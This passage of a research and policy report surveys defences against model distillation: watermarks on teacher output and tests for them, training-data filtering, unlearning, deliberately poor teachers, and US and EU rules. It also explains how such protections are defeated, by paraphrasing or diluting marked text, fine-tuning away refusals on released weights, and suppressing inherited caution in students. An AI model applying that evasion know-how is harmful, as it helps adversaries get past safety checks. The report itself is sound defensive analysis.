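A bonus for green tokens makes the teacher's text slightly worse. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, build on a scheme that avoids this. The key and the window give every token v a random-looking number R between 0 and 1, and the program picks the token with the largest value of

$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

where p is the teacher's probability for that token. Suppose the three words in the example get the numbers 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5. The results are about 0.25, 0.65 and 0.0005, so the teacher writes the second word. Averaged over all possible keys, each word comes up exactly as often as its probability requires. But the developer uses a fixed key, so the same window always brings the same numbers, and a student can learn the resulting preferences. TextSeal switches randomly between two keys so that a repeated question does not always get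 the same answer. The mark is weak wherever the teacher is almost certain of the next word, because the numbers then have little influence on the choice.

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a more sensitive test for such marks, which needs only the student's answers. They take a small unmarked model and calculate how its weights would shift if it trained on the suspect's answers. They do the same with fresh teacher text marked with the real key, and with text marked with 999 decoy keys that the teacher never used. After removing the shifts that unmarked models' answers also cause, they check which key's shift is most like the suspect's. The p-value is

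$$p = \frac{1 + \text{decoys that match at least as well as the real key}}{1 + \text{number of decoys}}$$

so it can't fall below 0.001 with 999 decoys.

The researchers distilled 1,200 students of 24 designs on mathematical reasoning. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the new test detected 79% of the students when the mark used the shortest window and 45% with the longest. The answers-only test from the 2024 study detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. Most of the students the new test missed had failed to learn the mathematics.

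### Marks designed for students

An ordinary watermark reaches the student by accident. Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, choose tokens that should be especially good at passing the mark on. They adapt antidistillation sampling, but use the stand-in student to find tokens that would make a real student write more green tokens later. With q for the stand-in's probability and L for the total probability it gives to green tokens, the adjustment for token w is

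$$\Delta(w) = q(w)\,\big(\mathbb{1}[w \text{ is green}] - L\big)$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other. Suppose the stand-in gives the three words the same probabilities as the teacher, and the second and third are green. Then L is 0.335, and the adjustments are −0.22, 0.16 and 0.06. A plain green list would give both green words the same bonus, while this method favours the one a student is more likely to use.

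For detection, the tester has the student continue n passages and calculates the share g of green tokens among its next words. With the student's weights, the tester can use exact probabilities instead of samples. The p-value is at most

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

For 560 green tokens out of 1,000, this formula gives 0.0007, about ten times the p-value from the z-test. It is deliberately cautious, which is sensible when the result may be used to support an accusation.

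Xu and colleagues trained 100 students on fully marked text and 100 on unmarked text. In the answers-only test, with a student from a different family than the stand-in, they detected 55% of the marked students without a false alarm, compared with 24% for a plain green list. A hundred clean students are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%. The mark also lowers the teacher's accuracy. At this strength, the teacher solved 67% of the grade-school mathematics problems, compared with around 80% at a weaker setting. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers to suspected distillers, which requires a reliable way to identify them.

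Ma and colleagues, whose trace rewriting can also make a student worse, tested a different kind of mark. The rewriting model inserts a secret association, such as an arbitrary code that equals a certain number, into 10% of the reasoning traces. The tester later gives the student the code and checks whether it replies with the number. The test needs only the student's answers to a few queries. With five queries, it detected the mark in 100% of trials for an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, 98% for a small Qwen student and 55% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, with no false alarms. With 20 queries, it detected the mark in at least 99% of trials for all three, with a false alarm rate of at most 2%.

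The trials varied the prompts but apparently reused the same students, so they show less about how often a newly trained student would carry the mark. The comparison with a green list is also uneven, because statistical marks need thousands of queries and the green list had detected neither Llama student after 20. The association is also written out in the text, so an honest customer who reads the reasoning may come across a meaningless equation, and a distiller who notices it in many traces could delete it.

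The main answers-only results are as follows.

| Mark and test | Share of training data marked | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list (Sander and colleagues) | About 10% | Average p-value below 10⁻⁵ | No rate given |
| TextSeal with decoy keys (Chang and colleagues) | 100% | 45% to 79% | 0.1% |
| Antidistillation fingerprinting (Xu and colleagues) | 100% | 55% | None in 100 |
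| Secret association, 20 queries (Ma and colleagues) | 10% | 99% to 100% | 0% to 2% |

### What weakens a mark

Unmarked training data dilute a statistical mark. With the longest window, the decoy-key test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the data was marked. Once 75% was marked, it detected more than 90% of students at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The 2024 study detected students with only about 10% marked, but they trained on 100,000 examples, compared with 1,900 here. The total amount of marked text therefore probably matters as well as its share. A student trained on as few as 1,900 marked examples can be detected, but a distiller with a small collection may escape detection by adding many examples from elsewhere. Pan and colleagues also found that marks can collide when a student learns from several marked teachers.

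Pan and colleagues showed that rewriting the teacher's text before training can remove a statistical mark completely. The secret association survived paraphrasing by a small model, which even made it easier to detect, but nobody has reported a test with a large one. Some forms of distillation involve little marked text. A distiller who uses the teacher only to grade a student's attempts receives scores, which leave almost no room for a mark. If he has another model reconstruct the teacher's reasoning from summaries, as Javaheri and colleagues did, most of the words in his training data come from that model.

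Chang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and light compression hardly affected detection, but additional fine-tuning on unmarked reasoning text reduced it much more. Even with the shortest window, their test then detected only 1% of students at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is no better than chance, although the students' mathematics scores had risen by almost five points. A test that used the weights and the distiller's own training data still detected 82%, so the mark was still in the weights, but a developer would rarely have that data. In the 2024 study, a test that used the weights but not the training data still found strong evidence after a second round of fine-tuning, though the p-value weakened from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. A distiller who publishes the student's weights is therefore easier to catch than one who offers the student only over the internet.

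The tester must also ask about the subject the student was distilled on. Chang and colleagues tested 100 students distilled on mathematics, using the longest window and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The test detected 83% of them with prompts from the same mathematics collection, 10% with grade-school problems, 4% with programming tasks and 1% with general chat. A developer who suspects that someone distilled its model on chemistry would have to test the student on chemistry, and a negative result in one field would not rule out distillation in another.

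### What a positive test proves

A watermark does not stop a student from learning. Sander and colleagues found that a student trained entirely on marked text averaged 15.7% across four tests, compared with 15.8% for one trained on unmarked text. A developer should expect this, because the mark is meant to preserve the quality of the text for paying customers. The secret association likewise leaves the useful parts of the reasoning in place, so the student already has the capability by the time a test detects either mark.

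A positive test can support the claim that a student trained on a certain teacher's text, but it does not show how the student's developer got that text. The developer may have bought conversations from a reseller, or workers it paid to write training examples may have used the teacher without telling anyone. Anthropic designed Claude's mark to carry no information about a person, organisation or chat. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that Anthropic needs account records to identify who collected the answers. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026), Anthropic does not regard the mark as definitive proof that Claude wrote a text.

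Claude's mark covers the channel that distillers use most. United Nations University reports that it applies worldwide, including to requests from other companies' software. But all the distillation campaigns for which Anthropic has published dates took place before August 2026, so the mark came too late for them. Anthropic says the mark may also be unreliable on some older Claude models when a customer changes the settings that control how the model picks its words.

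All of these tests also require access to the student. A company that sells its student or publishes the weights lets outsiders use it, so the original model's developer can collect its answers as evidence. Someone who distills a chemistry assistant for personal use can keep it on his own computer, where the developer can't test it.

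## What limits distillation once the weights are released

Once a teacher's weights are released, its developer can monitor neither the teacher nor the student. The distiller runs the teacher on his own machines, so the developer has no accounts to close, no logs to search and no way to limit the rate of queries. The distiller also chooses how the teacher samples its tokens, and he can record the probability it gives every possible token at each position.

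*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* describes a distiller by three limits: how many requests he can make, how many different questions he has, and which inputs and outputs the service allows. With a released model, only the cost of computing limits his requests, and he has access to every input and output. He still has to find good questions, which the paper describes as costly on a large scale. That may slow a company that wants to improve a general assistant, but Kaunismaa and colleagues used only 5,000 questions in their chemistry experiment.

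Generating answers on that scale also takes little computing. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 70-billion-parameter teacher needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations to write the 9.7 million tokens of answers in that experiment. The chip in the earlier training example would take about an hour. Chips usually generate text much less efficiently than this estimate assumes, but even several days would be no great obstacle.

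Someone who has the weights can also fine-tune them directly, which is usually simpler than distillation because most safeguards fail within a few hundred steps. Distillation becomes more attractive as safeguards get better at withstanding fine-tuning. It is also attractive when the adversary has another model that knows more about the hazardous field but is worse at the science around it.

### Which hosted measures disappear

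Most of the measures for hosted models depend on something that the developer gives up on release.

| Measure | What it depends on | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks, bans and traffic analysis | Accounts and request logs | Lost |
| Hiding probabilities and reasoning | A server that decides what to return | Lost |
| Antidistillation sampling | Control of how the model picks tokens | Lost |
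| Trace rewriting | A second model that edits the reasoning | Lost |
| Shared seeds | Account counts, a secret key and control of the random numbers | Lost |
| Output watermark | Usually, control of how the model picks tokens | Lost, unless the weights carry the mark |
| Refusals | The weights | Kept, but easy to remove |

Savani and colleagues' antidistillation sampling changes the teacher's output probabilities during generation but doesn't change its weights, so anyone who runs the same weights with ordinary sampling gets the original answers. Diao and colleagues' shared seeds fail similarly because each user of a released model supplies their own random numbers. A developer could publish a protective sampling program with the weights but could not make anyone use it.

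A watermark might survive if the developer trained the model on its own marked text, so that the weights produced the mark by themselves. But anyone could weaken the mark by fine-tuning the model on unmarked text.

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a method for trying to identify a student's teacher from a list of candidates, whoever runs the teacher. It uses the student's weights but not the teacher's weights or the training data, so it helps only if the distiller has published the student's weights.

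Research on distillation defences has mostly assumed that the developer hosts the teacher model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists resistance to harmful distillation as a priority, but the future work it proposes is better antidistillation sampling and services that detect unwanted distillation. Both require the developer to control the server. If the weights are to be released, the developer has to build any protection into them beforehand or release a different model.

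### Filtering the training data

The most direct protection is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology relevant to weapons. A program first checked every document against a list of technical terms and flagged those containing two or more. About 92% of documents in the main training stage passed this check. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document. A milder version ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the final training stage and kept those classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

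The filtered models did no better than guessing on a strict version of a biosecurity test, in which a model rates each possible answer without seeing the others. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered topics. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the filtered topics.

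The full attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning and expect the real obstacle to be getting good training text. They note that the biosecurity test and related datasets cost more than $200,000 to produce. Distillation weakens this argument because an adversary might get useful text from a better-informed teacher instead of paying experts to collect it. Filtering may therefore protect less well when the adversary uses the filtered model as the student.

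Rosati and colleagues slowed relearning in the unfiltered model just by rescaling its weights, and they conclude that filtering itself may add little or no resistance to relearning. That question matters little when the filtered model is the teacher. But they also argue that filtering out a set of harmful documents does not remove knowledge that carries over from other documents, and a student could learn that knowledge from the teacher's answers.

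Filtering has a clearer weakness when the prompt supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. A filtered teacher could therefore explain hazardous text to a student. But the distiller would already need that text and could train the student on it directly, so the teacher would contribute only its skill at explaining.

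Without such text, a filtered teacher has few hazardous facts to pass on. It can still teach general biology, which O'Brien and colleagues tried to preserve. If the student is an ordinary, unfiltered model, learning this biology might help it use hazardous knowledge it already has, as training on harmless answers seems to have done in chemistry. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are unlikely to be used as teachers, because they are weaker than other released models of similar size.

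*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a more precise filter, which removes individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents. The paper reports that this gives a better balance between removing dangerous abilities and keeping useful ones, and that it becomes more effective as models grow. It does not establish this trend beyond about 7 billion parameters, and it warns that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Greater precision also has a drawback for distillation, because the more ordinary biology a filter preserves, the more of it the model can teach.

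Casper and colleagues also discuss giving a model false beliefs about hazardous procedures. In principle this could hinder distillation more than ignorance does, since a student model would learn the errors, but it has not worked well so far. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite hazardous papers to include mistakes, then added the rewritten papers to the training data. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and training on the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the biosecurity test. They suspect the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

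### Unlearning followed by distillation

Filtering requires a developer to train a model from scratch on cleaned data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) instead start from a finished model and use distillation itself as a protection.

Lee and colleagues first tested whether two models can give the same answers but relearn something at different speeds. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. Then they trained two students, the bilingual model and one with random starting weights, to match the English-only model's probabilities. Both came to behave almost exactly like the English-only model, even on Korean text. When fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual student quickly recovered the language, while the other student learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did. The formerly bilingual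 student's weights had evidently retained some Korean that its outputs no longer showed.

A developer has no perfectly ignorant model to copy, so Lee and colleagues next applied ordinary unlearning to the bilingual model and distilled the result into a student that started from random weights. The student kept the English and was much slower to relearn Korean than its teacher. In some experiments it was nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

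Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which only partly erases the old weights. The developer first applies ordinary unlearning, then damages the resulting weights, and finally repairs the damaged model by distilling the undamaged one into it. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

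where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to erase and β sets the strength of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.8 that draws a noise value of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.35. At an α of 0 nothing changes, and when α and β are both 1 the student starts from random weights. More damage made the model slower to relearn but also took longer to repair.

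At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation. The saving may be smaller than that, because Lee and colleagues counted training steps, and each distillation step also runs the teacher. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter and prediction takes two, so a teacher of the same size adds a third to the computation. UNDO would then need 80% to 107% of the computation for training from scratch, but it would still need labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

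Those results come from models with about 100 million parameters. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma 2 2B, a released model from Google, and tested its knowledge of hazardous biology and cybersecurity. UNDO made the model slower to relearn this knowledge but lowered its general knowledge score by 4.88% on average, and other methods gave a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this result to the short repair stage, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training, though a large developer could use more.

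Their experiments also suggest that an adversary who distilled an unlearned model would not get most of the unwanted ability. Most of it did not transfer to the students, even though they learned from the teacher's full probabilities, as a distiller of a released model could. How much transferred depended on the unlearning method. In an arithmetic experiment, one method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Another left it with 62% and 6.8%, and the student distilled from it was less resistant to relearning.

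However, the students did learn what the teacher was allowed to keep, which is what a distiller interested in a neighbouring subject wants. An adversary would also start with a trained student, which may already know what the teacher has unlearned. And a teacher can pass on knowledge through unrelated outputs. In Mansurov and colleagues' science benchmark experiment, even students that received only number sequences from the teacher improved. That teacher still had its knowledge in usable form, so the result may not apply to a teacher that has undergone unlearning, but it is a reason to test for such leaks.

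### Weights trained to be poor teachers

A developer could also try to make the model itself a bad teacher, whatever the subject. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, did this with image classifiers. They trained a "nasty teacher" to give the right answer but misleading probabilities for the wrong ones. With p for its probabilities, r for those of an ordinary network, y for the correct answer and T for the temperature, the training minimises

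$$-\log p_y - \omega\, T^2\, D\big(p^{(T)} \,\Vert\, r^{(T)}\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers. D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, so the second term rewards the teacher for differing from the ordinary network, and ω sets how much that term counts. Such a teacher might recognise a dog correctly but also give "bird" a high probability, which would teach a student a false resemblance between dogs and birds.

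On a set of photographs in 100 categories, the nasty teacher's accuracy was 77.42%, almost the same as an ordinary teacher's 77.44%. A small student that reached 69.12% without a teacher reached 73.11% with the ordinary one and only 3.45% with the nasty one. A larger student's accuracy fell much less, from 77.44% to 74.81%. *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) later presented ways around this protection, which improved learning from nasty teachers by up to 68.63%. A distiller could also ignore the misleading probabilities and keep only the teacher's top answer, which is about as accurate as an ordinary teacher's.

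Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, extended the idea to language models. They use reinforcement learning to retrain the teacher so that it maximises

$$R_{\text{task}} - \beta\, D(\text{new} \,\Vert\, \text{original}) + \eta\, D(\text{new} \,\Vert\, \text{small model})$$

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second keeps the retrained teacher close to the original. The third compares the retrained teacher with a small model that stands in for the student. When η is positive, training pushes the teacher away from the small model and makes the teacher harder to learn from, while a negative η makes it easier.

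The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a mathematics test and a test of common-sense knowledge. Each student learned from its teacher's probabilities for text that the student had generated.

| Model | Gemma, mathematics | Gemma, common sense | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 63.9 | 78.6 | 62.5 | 83.7 |
| "Undistillable" teacher | 64.9 | 79.1 | 65.1 | 83.9 |
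| Student before distillation | 41.3 | 68.9 | 52.6 | 74.4 |
| Student of the original teacher | 49.5 | 70.5 | 50.2 | 74.0 |
| Student of the "undistillable" teacher | 16.5 | 27.6 | 21.5 | 26.3 |

Students distilled from the retrained teachers did far worse than they had before distillation. Many reached a correct intermediate answer, began checking it needlessly and then switched to a wrong one. The retrained teachers were also more likely to rate a student's wrong answer above its right one. For Gemma, the rate rose from 22.8% to 38.5% of the mathematics problems. Retraining can also have serious side effects on the teacher. When Zhan and colleagues retrained the Qwen teacher on mathematics alone, it scored 48.2% on a broad test of professional knowledge, compared with 65.5% for the original.

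These results are weak evidence about what a distiller who has the weights could do. The main experiments do not test a distiller who retrains the teacher before learning from it, although the method itself shows that moderate retraining can make a teacher easier or harder to learn from. If the unmodified model is also public, as with Gemma and Qwen, the distiller can use that instead. The teachers retrained with this method also still write correct answers, so a student fine-tuned on that text might do well even if the teacher's probabilities would have misled it.

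Other papers state this limit explicitly. *DOGe* (2025) also modifies the teacher, but requires the protection to hold only against a distiller who has nothing but the teacher's outputs. *RAPID* (2026) builds a protective signal into an image generator, so that every picture carries it. According to the paper, this should help with released models if the distiller trains on finished pictures, but the paper makes no such claim for a distiller who uses the model's internal predictions.

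Even if a student with the same starting weights as its teacher inherits the teacher's caution, whoever trains the student may be able to suppress it. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) show that the trainer of such a student can find an inherited trait by comparing the changes in the student's weights across several datasets, and can then suppress it without knowing in advance what it is. They tested this on preferences for animals, so it may work less well on refusals.

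Even a perfect method of this kind would make released models much less useful to the many people who distill or adapt them for legitimate work, because student models trained on their outputs would perform poorly.

### Smaller and later releases

A developer can also keep its best model on its own servers and release a weaker one. Distilling from a weaker model generally transfers less capability, as it did with the older Claude model in the chemistry experiment. The stronger model may still be available over the internet, but anyone distilling from it that way has to get past the developer's account controls.

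However, a model's size is a poor guide to how much skill can be distilled from it. Developers often make small models by distilling large ones, so a small release can contain much of the larger model's skill. Someone who wanted to distill skill at contest mathematics would have lost little if DeepSeek had released only R1's 32-billion-parameter student. If the model being trained is small, the capacity gap can further reduce the difference between learning from the larger model and learning from the smaller one. A developer would therefore need to check that the smaller model is weaker in the sciences most relevant to the danger.

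Delaying a model's release gives other protections time to improve. It may also give other released models time to catch up, so that the release adds little to what an adversary could already use. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that released models trail hosted ones by six to twelve months, so a year's delay may be long enough. But if a competitor releases an equally good model in the meantime, adversaries can use that one, and the delay protects nobody. Honest users, such as researchers who need to inspect the weights, also have to wait.

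### What a direct test would need

No one appears to have published a test of distillation from a tamper-resistant released model. Lee and colleagues come closest, but they started with students that had random or damaged weights and measured how fast those students relearned a forbidden skill. An adversary would start with a capable student and want to know whether training it on the protected model's permitted answers makes it better at hazardous work.

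The models from *Deep Ignorance* could provide a useful comparison, since they are public and some differ only in their training data. Researchers could train identical students on harmless biology answers from a filtered and an unfiltered model, then compare the students' scores on the biosecurity test. If both students gained equally, filtering would have done nothing to stop distillation through harmless answers. The students would have to be weak enough to learn from these limited teachers, so a test with stronger models would be more informative.

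### Other available models

All these protections apply to one model, and an adversary can choose another. Kaunismaa and colleagues call this an ecosystem-level risk. They compare distillation with earlier work in which an adversary divides a harmful task between a strong, safeguarded model and a weaker one without safeguards. That adversary needs both models for every task, whereas a distiller needs the strong model only while collecting its answers. Nothing the strong model's developer does afterward affects the student model.

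How much one developer's precautions achieve depends on which other models are available. If five released models are about equally good at chemistry, hardening four of them leaves an adversary with the fifth. The precautions matter more if the hardened model is well ahead of the others, because the adversary then has to settle for a weaker one. But a model that is well ahead is also the most useful teacher, and hardening its weights does not stop it from answering permitted questions.

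Protections also have to preserve enough of a model's harmless abilities for developers to adopt them and users to accept them. Casper and colleagues argue that research on tamper resistance must balance removing harmful abilities against damaging harmless ones, so that safer models remain competitive. If a protected model is noticeably worse at ordinary biology, biologists will use an unprotected one, and other developers will have a reason to keep making unprotected models.

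No one can recall the models that are already public. Even if every developer began filtering its training data tomorrow, adversaries could still use today's unfiltered models as students. These students would gradually fall behind newer models, but the teachers would keep improving, and the same student can gain more from a better teacher. The student's size and earlier training must eventually limit these gains, though nobody has measured where that limit lies.

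## Rules on model weights, training compute and model outputs

Most rules for AI models apply to the weights, the computation used in training, or what customers may do with the outputs. Distillation can weaken all three kinds of rule because the student model has its own weights, may need little computation to train, and may come from a developer who never agreed to the teacher's terms of service.

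### Duties to protect the weights

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, which it calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

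A developer can meet a duty to secure its weights while a customer distills the model through an ordinary account. But a regulator could ask the developer to treat distillation as one of the risks it has a duty to reduce.

The student model is regulated only if it qualifies on its own. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place such models on the European market, so someone who keeps a chemistry assistant on his own computer would not have these duties.

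### How the EU counts a student's training

The European Commission uses two thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model that can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train normally counts as general-purpose. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

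For the lower threshold, a developer counts only the operations that directly update the model's weights. For the higher one, it also counts the operations that produced any private synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model. If a teacher model writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the best ten, the operations used to produce all 100 count. The operations used earlier to train any existing weights that the developer builds on also count.

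However, the developer need not count the compute used to train a "parent" model used in distillation. It can also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since such data may be indistinguishable from other public text.

In an invented example, a teacher model has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 40 trillion tokens. It writes 3.2 million answers of 5,000 tokens each, and a distiller keeps 800,000 of them in a private dataset. The student is a 70-billion-parameter model that somebody else trained on 15 trillion tokens. The totals below assume six operations per parameter per token for training and two for writing.

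| Computation | Operations | Counts towards the student's 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original training of the student's base model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Writing all 3.2 million answers | 6.4 × 10²¹ | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on the 800,000 answers kept | 1.7 × 10²¹ | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | No |

The student's total is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 63% of the threshold, and distillation contributed about 0.1% of that total. If the teacher's training also counted, the total would be more than five times the threshold. If the distiller kept selecting answers at the same rate, it could keep roughly 370 million of them before the student crossed the threshold.

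A distiller who uses a hosted teacher usually doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has, and so can't properly calculate the compute used to generate its answers. The Commission expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%. That accuracy would matter for a student close to the threshold, but here even a tenfold error in the compute for the answers would change the total by only 1%.

Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary, seems to describe the rules differently. It suggests that the original model's computation counts for distilled versions and for quantized ones, which store the same weights less precisely. This makes sense for quantization, which builds on existing weights, but it is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for parent models when the student learns only from the teacher's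 text.

The exclusion has a good reason, because if students inherited their teachers' totals, a student with 1.5 billion parameters could count as a systemic risk even if it had learned very little. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and it can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Designation is a better way to deal with an unusually capable student because the Commission can consider the student's abilities, though it would first have to know that the student exists.

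### Service terms and open licences

OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, so distilling those models for that purpose can be a breach of contract. DeepSeek, by contrast, released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allows others to distill it.

To enforce its terms in court, a developer has to identify the user and prove that he accepted the terms and broke them. It also needs a judgment he can't ignore, and a foreign company with no American property may not care about an American one. Someone who bought other people's conversations may never have accepted the terms, and a watermark can't show who accepted them.

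A claim based on ownership may not be much easier. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) describes the question of who ultimately owns the data in AI systems as fraught.

A restrictive licence would be even harder to enforce on a teacher model whose weights have been released, because the developer has no record of how people use it. With an open licence, honest users at least know whether they may distil the model.

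### American sanctions and executive measures

The US government could punish some foreign distillers without a new law. In March 2026, IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* suggested putting them on the Entity List, which restricts foreign organisations' access to American technology. It also proposed examining sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. That law covers the theft of trade secrets, and it is unclear whether answers that a company sells to the public count as trade secrets. A developer would probably have a stronger claim if the distiller had extracted model reasoning that the developer deliberately hides.

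Kratsios's White House memorandum followed on 23 April. In a second memo, IAPS (2026) argued that the government should add specific accountability measures and address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Johnson reports that in July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. The joint advisory in September recommended only voluntary steps.

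By mid-October, the accusations had not led the government to put any Chinese developer of released models on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The Commerce Department did add seven Southeast Asian companies to the list on 23 November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One was Megaspeed, a data-centre company that federal agents had investigated over suspected chip smuggling.

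The government has gone further in restricting computing power. Lau and colleagues describe an interim rule of 16 November that addresses Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres. Elbaum (2026) argues correctly in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that export controls on hardware cannot stop the flow of model outputs, but a company still needs many chips to train a strong base model or run a long course of reinforcement learning. Chip controls therefore hinder a company with commercial ambitions more than they hinder someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model for a few hours.

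### Bills in Congress

Congress has also considered sanctions. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on 15 April. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, the bill would order an assessment of distillation attacks, create a public list of the attackers and authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later, by 43 votes to none. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031.

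On 5 August, Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues from both parties introduced a similar bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. Under this bill, too, the government would publish a list of offenders. The Commerce Department would then impose export controls on them and the Treasury financial sanctions, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026).

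Two other bills would help developers defend themselves. A July bill would let them share more information about distillation and other threats, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. The AI Cyber Defense Act, from October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards against them. NIST would have to begin within 180 days, The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026) reports.

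None of the four appears to have become law by early December. Their best chance was the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Lau and colleagues list BLADE among the proposals that lawmakers circulated for it in November. On 4 December, however, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to include three bills on chips. The article named no bill on distillation, but Congress had not yet published the final text, so a distillation measure could still have been in it.

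Bills lapse if they don't pass by the end of a Congress, and the next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Democrats will then control both chambers. Both sanctions bills have had support from both parties, so their sponsors could well try again.

The two sanctions bills would leave large gaps even if Congress passed them. They target foreign adversaries who extract features of closed-source, American-owned models, not Americans who distill a hosted model in the United States or anyone who uses a released model as a teacher.

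Sanctions also can't withdraw a student model whose weights are already public. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes a November report in which two House committee chairmen called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, partly because of distillation. They found that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support and that Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot. A broad ban would therefore disrupt American businesses, while anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it privately.

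### International limits on training

Some proposed international agreements would limit the training of powerful models worldwide. The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has drafted one that would cap training compute and require monitoring of AI chips. How much such a cap would restrict distillation depends on what counts toward it.

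Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Training the 70-billion-parameter base model from the earlier example would break the limit, but fine-tuning it on 800,000 answers would use only about 1/600 of the allowed compute. A separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training of existing models wouldn't stop the fine-tuning either, since it would use about 1/60 of that amount. Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total would put the student over the limit, but inspectors would then need a reliable record of where the student's training data came from.

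An inspector at a data centre could count the chips, measure their power use and check how long they run. At the speed assumed earlier, training the base model would take 2,000 chips about three months and would be hard to hide in a monitored facility. The fine-tuning would take only 64 chips about 18 hours, and the inspector couldn't tell from these measurements whether a person or a model had written the training text.

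Inspectors with access to the training data might recognise text written by a model, but they would still have to establish which model wrote it and whether that model's developer had agreed to its use. At the data centre running the teacher model, they would see a service answering questions, as it does for every customer.

Inspectors could learn more by testing the student model for dangerous capabilities, but only if its owner declared it or they found it themselves. An agreement could still slow distillation indirectly by preventing the training of stronger teacher and base models, though adversaries would keep the models they already have.

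### The case for permitting distillation

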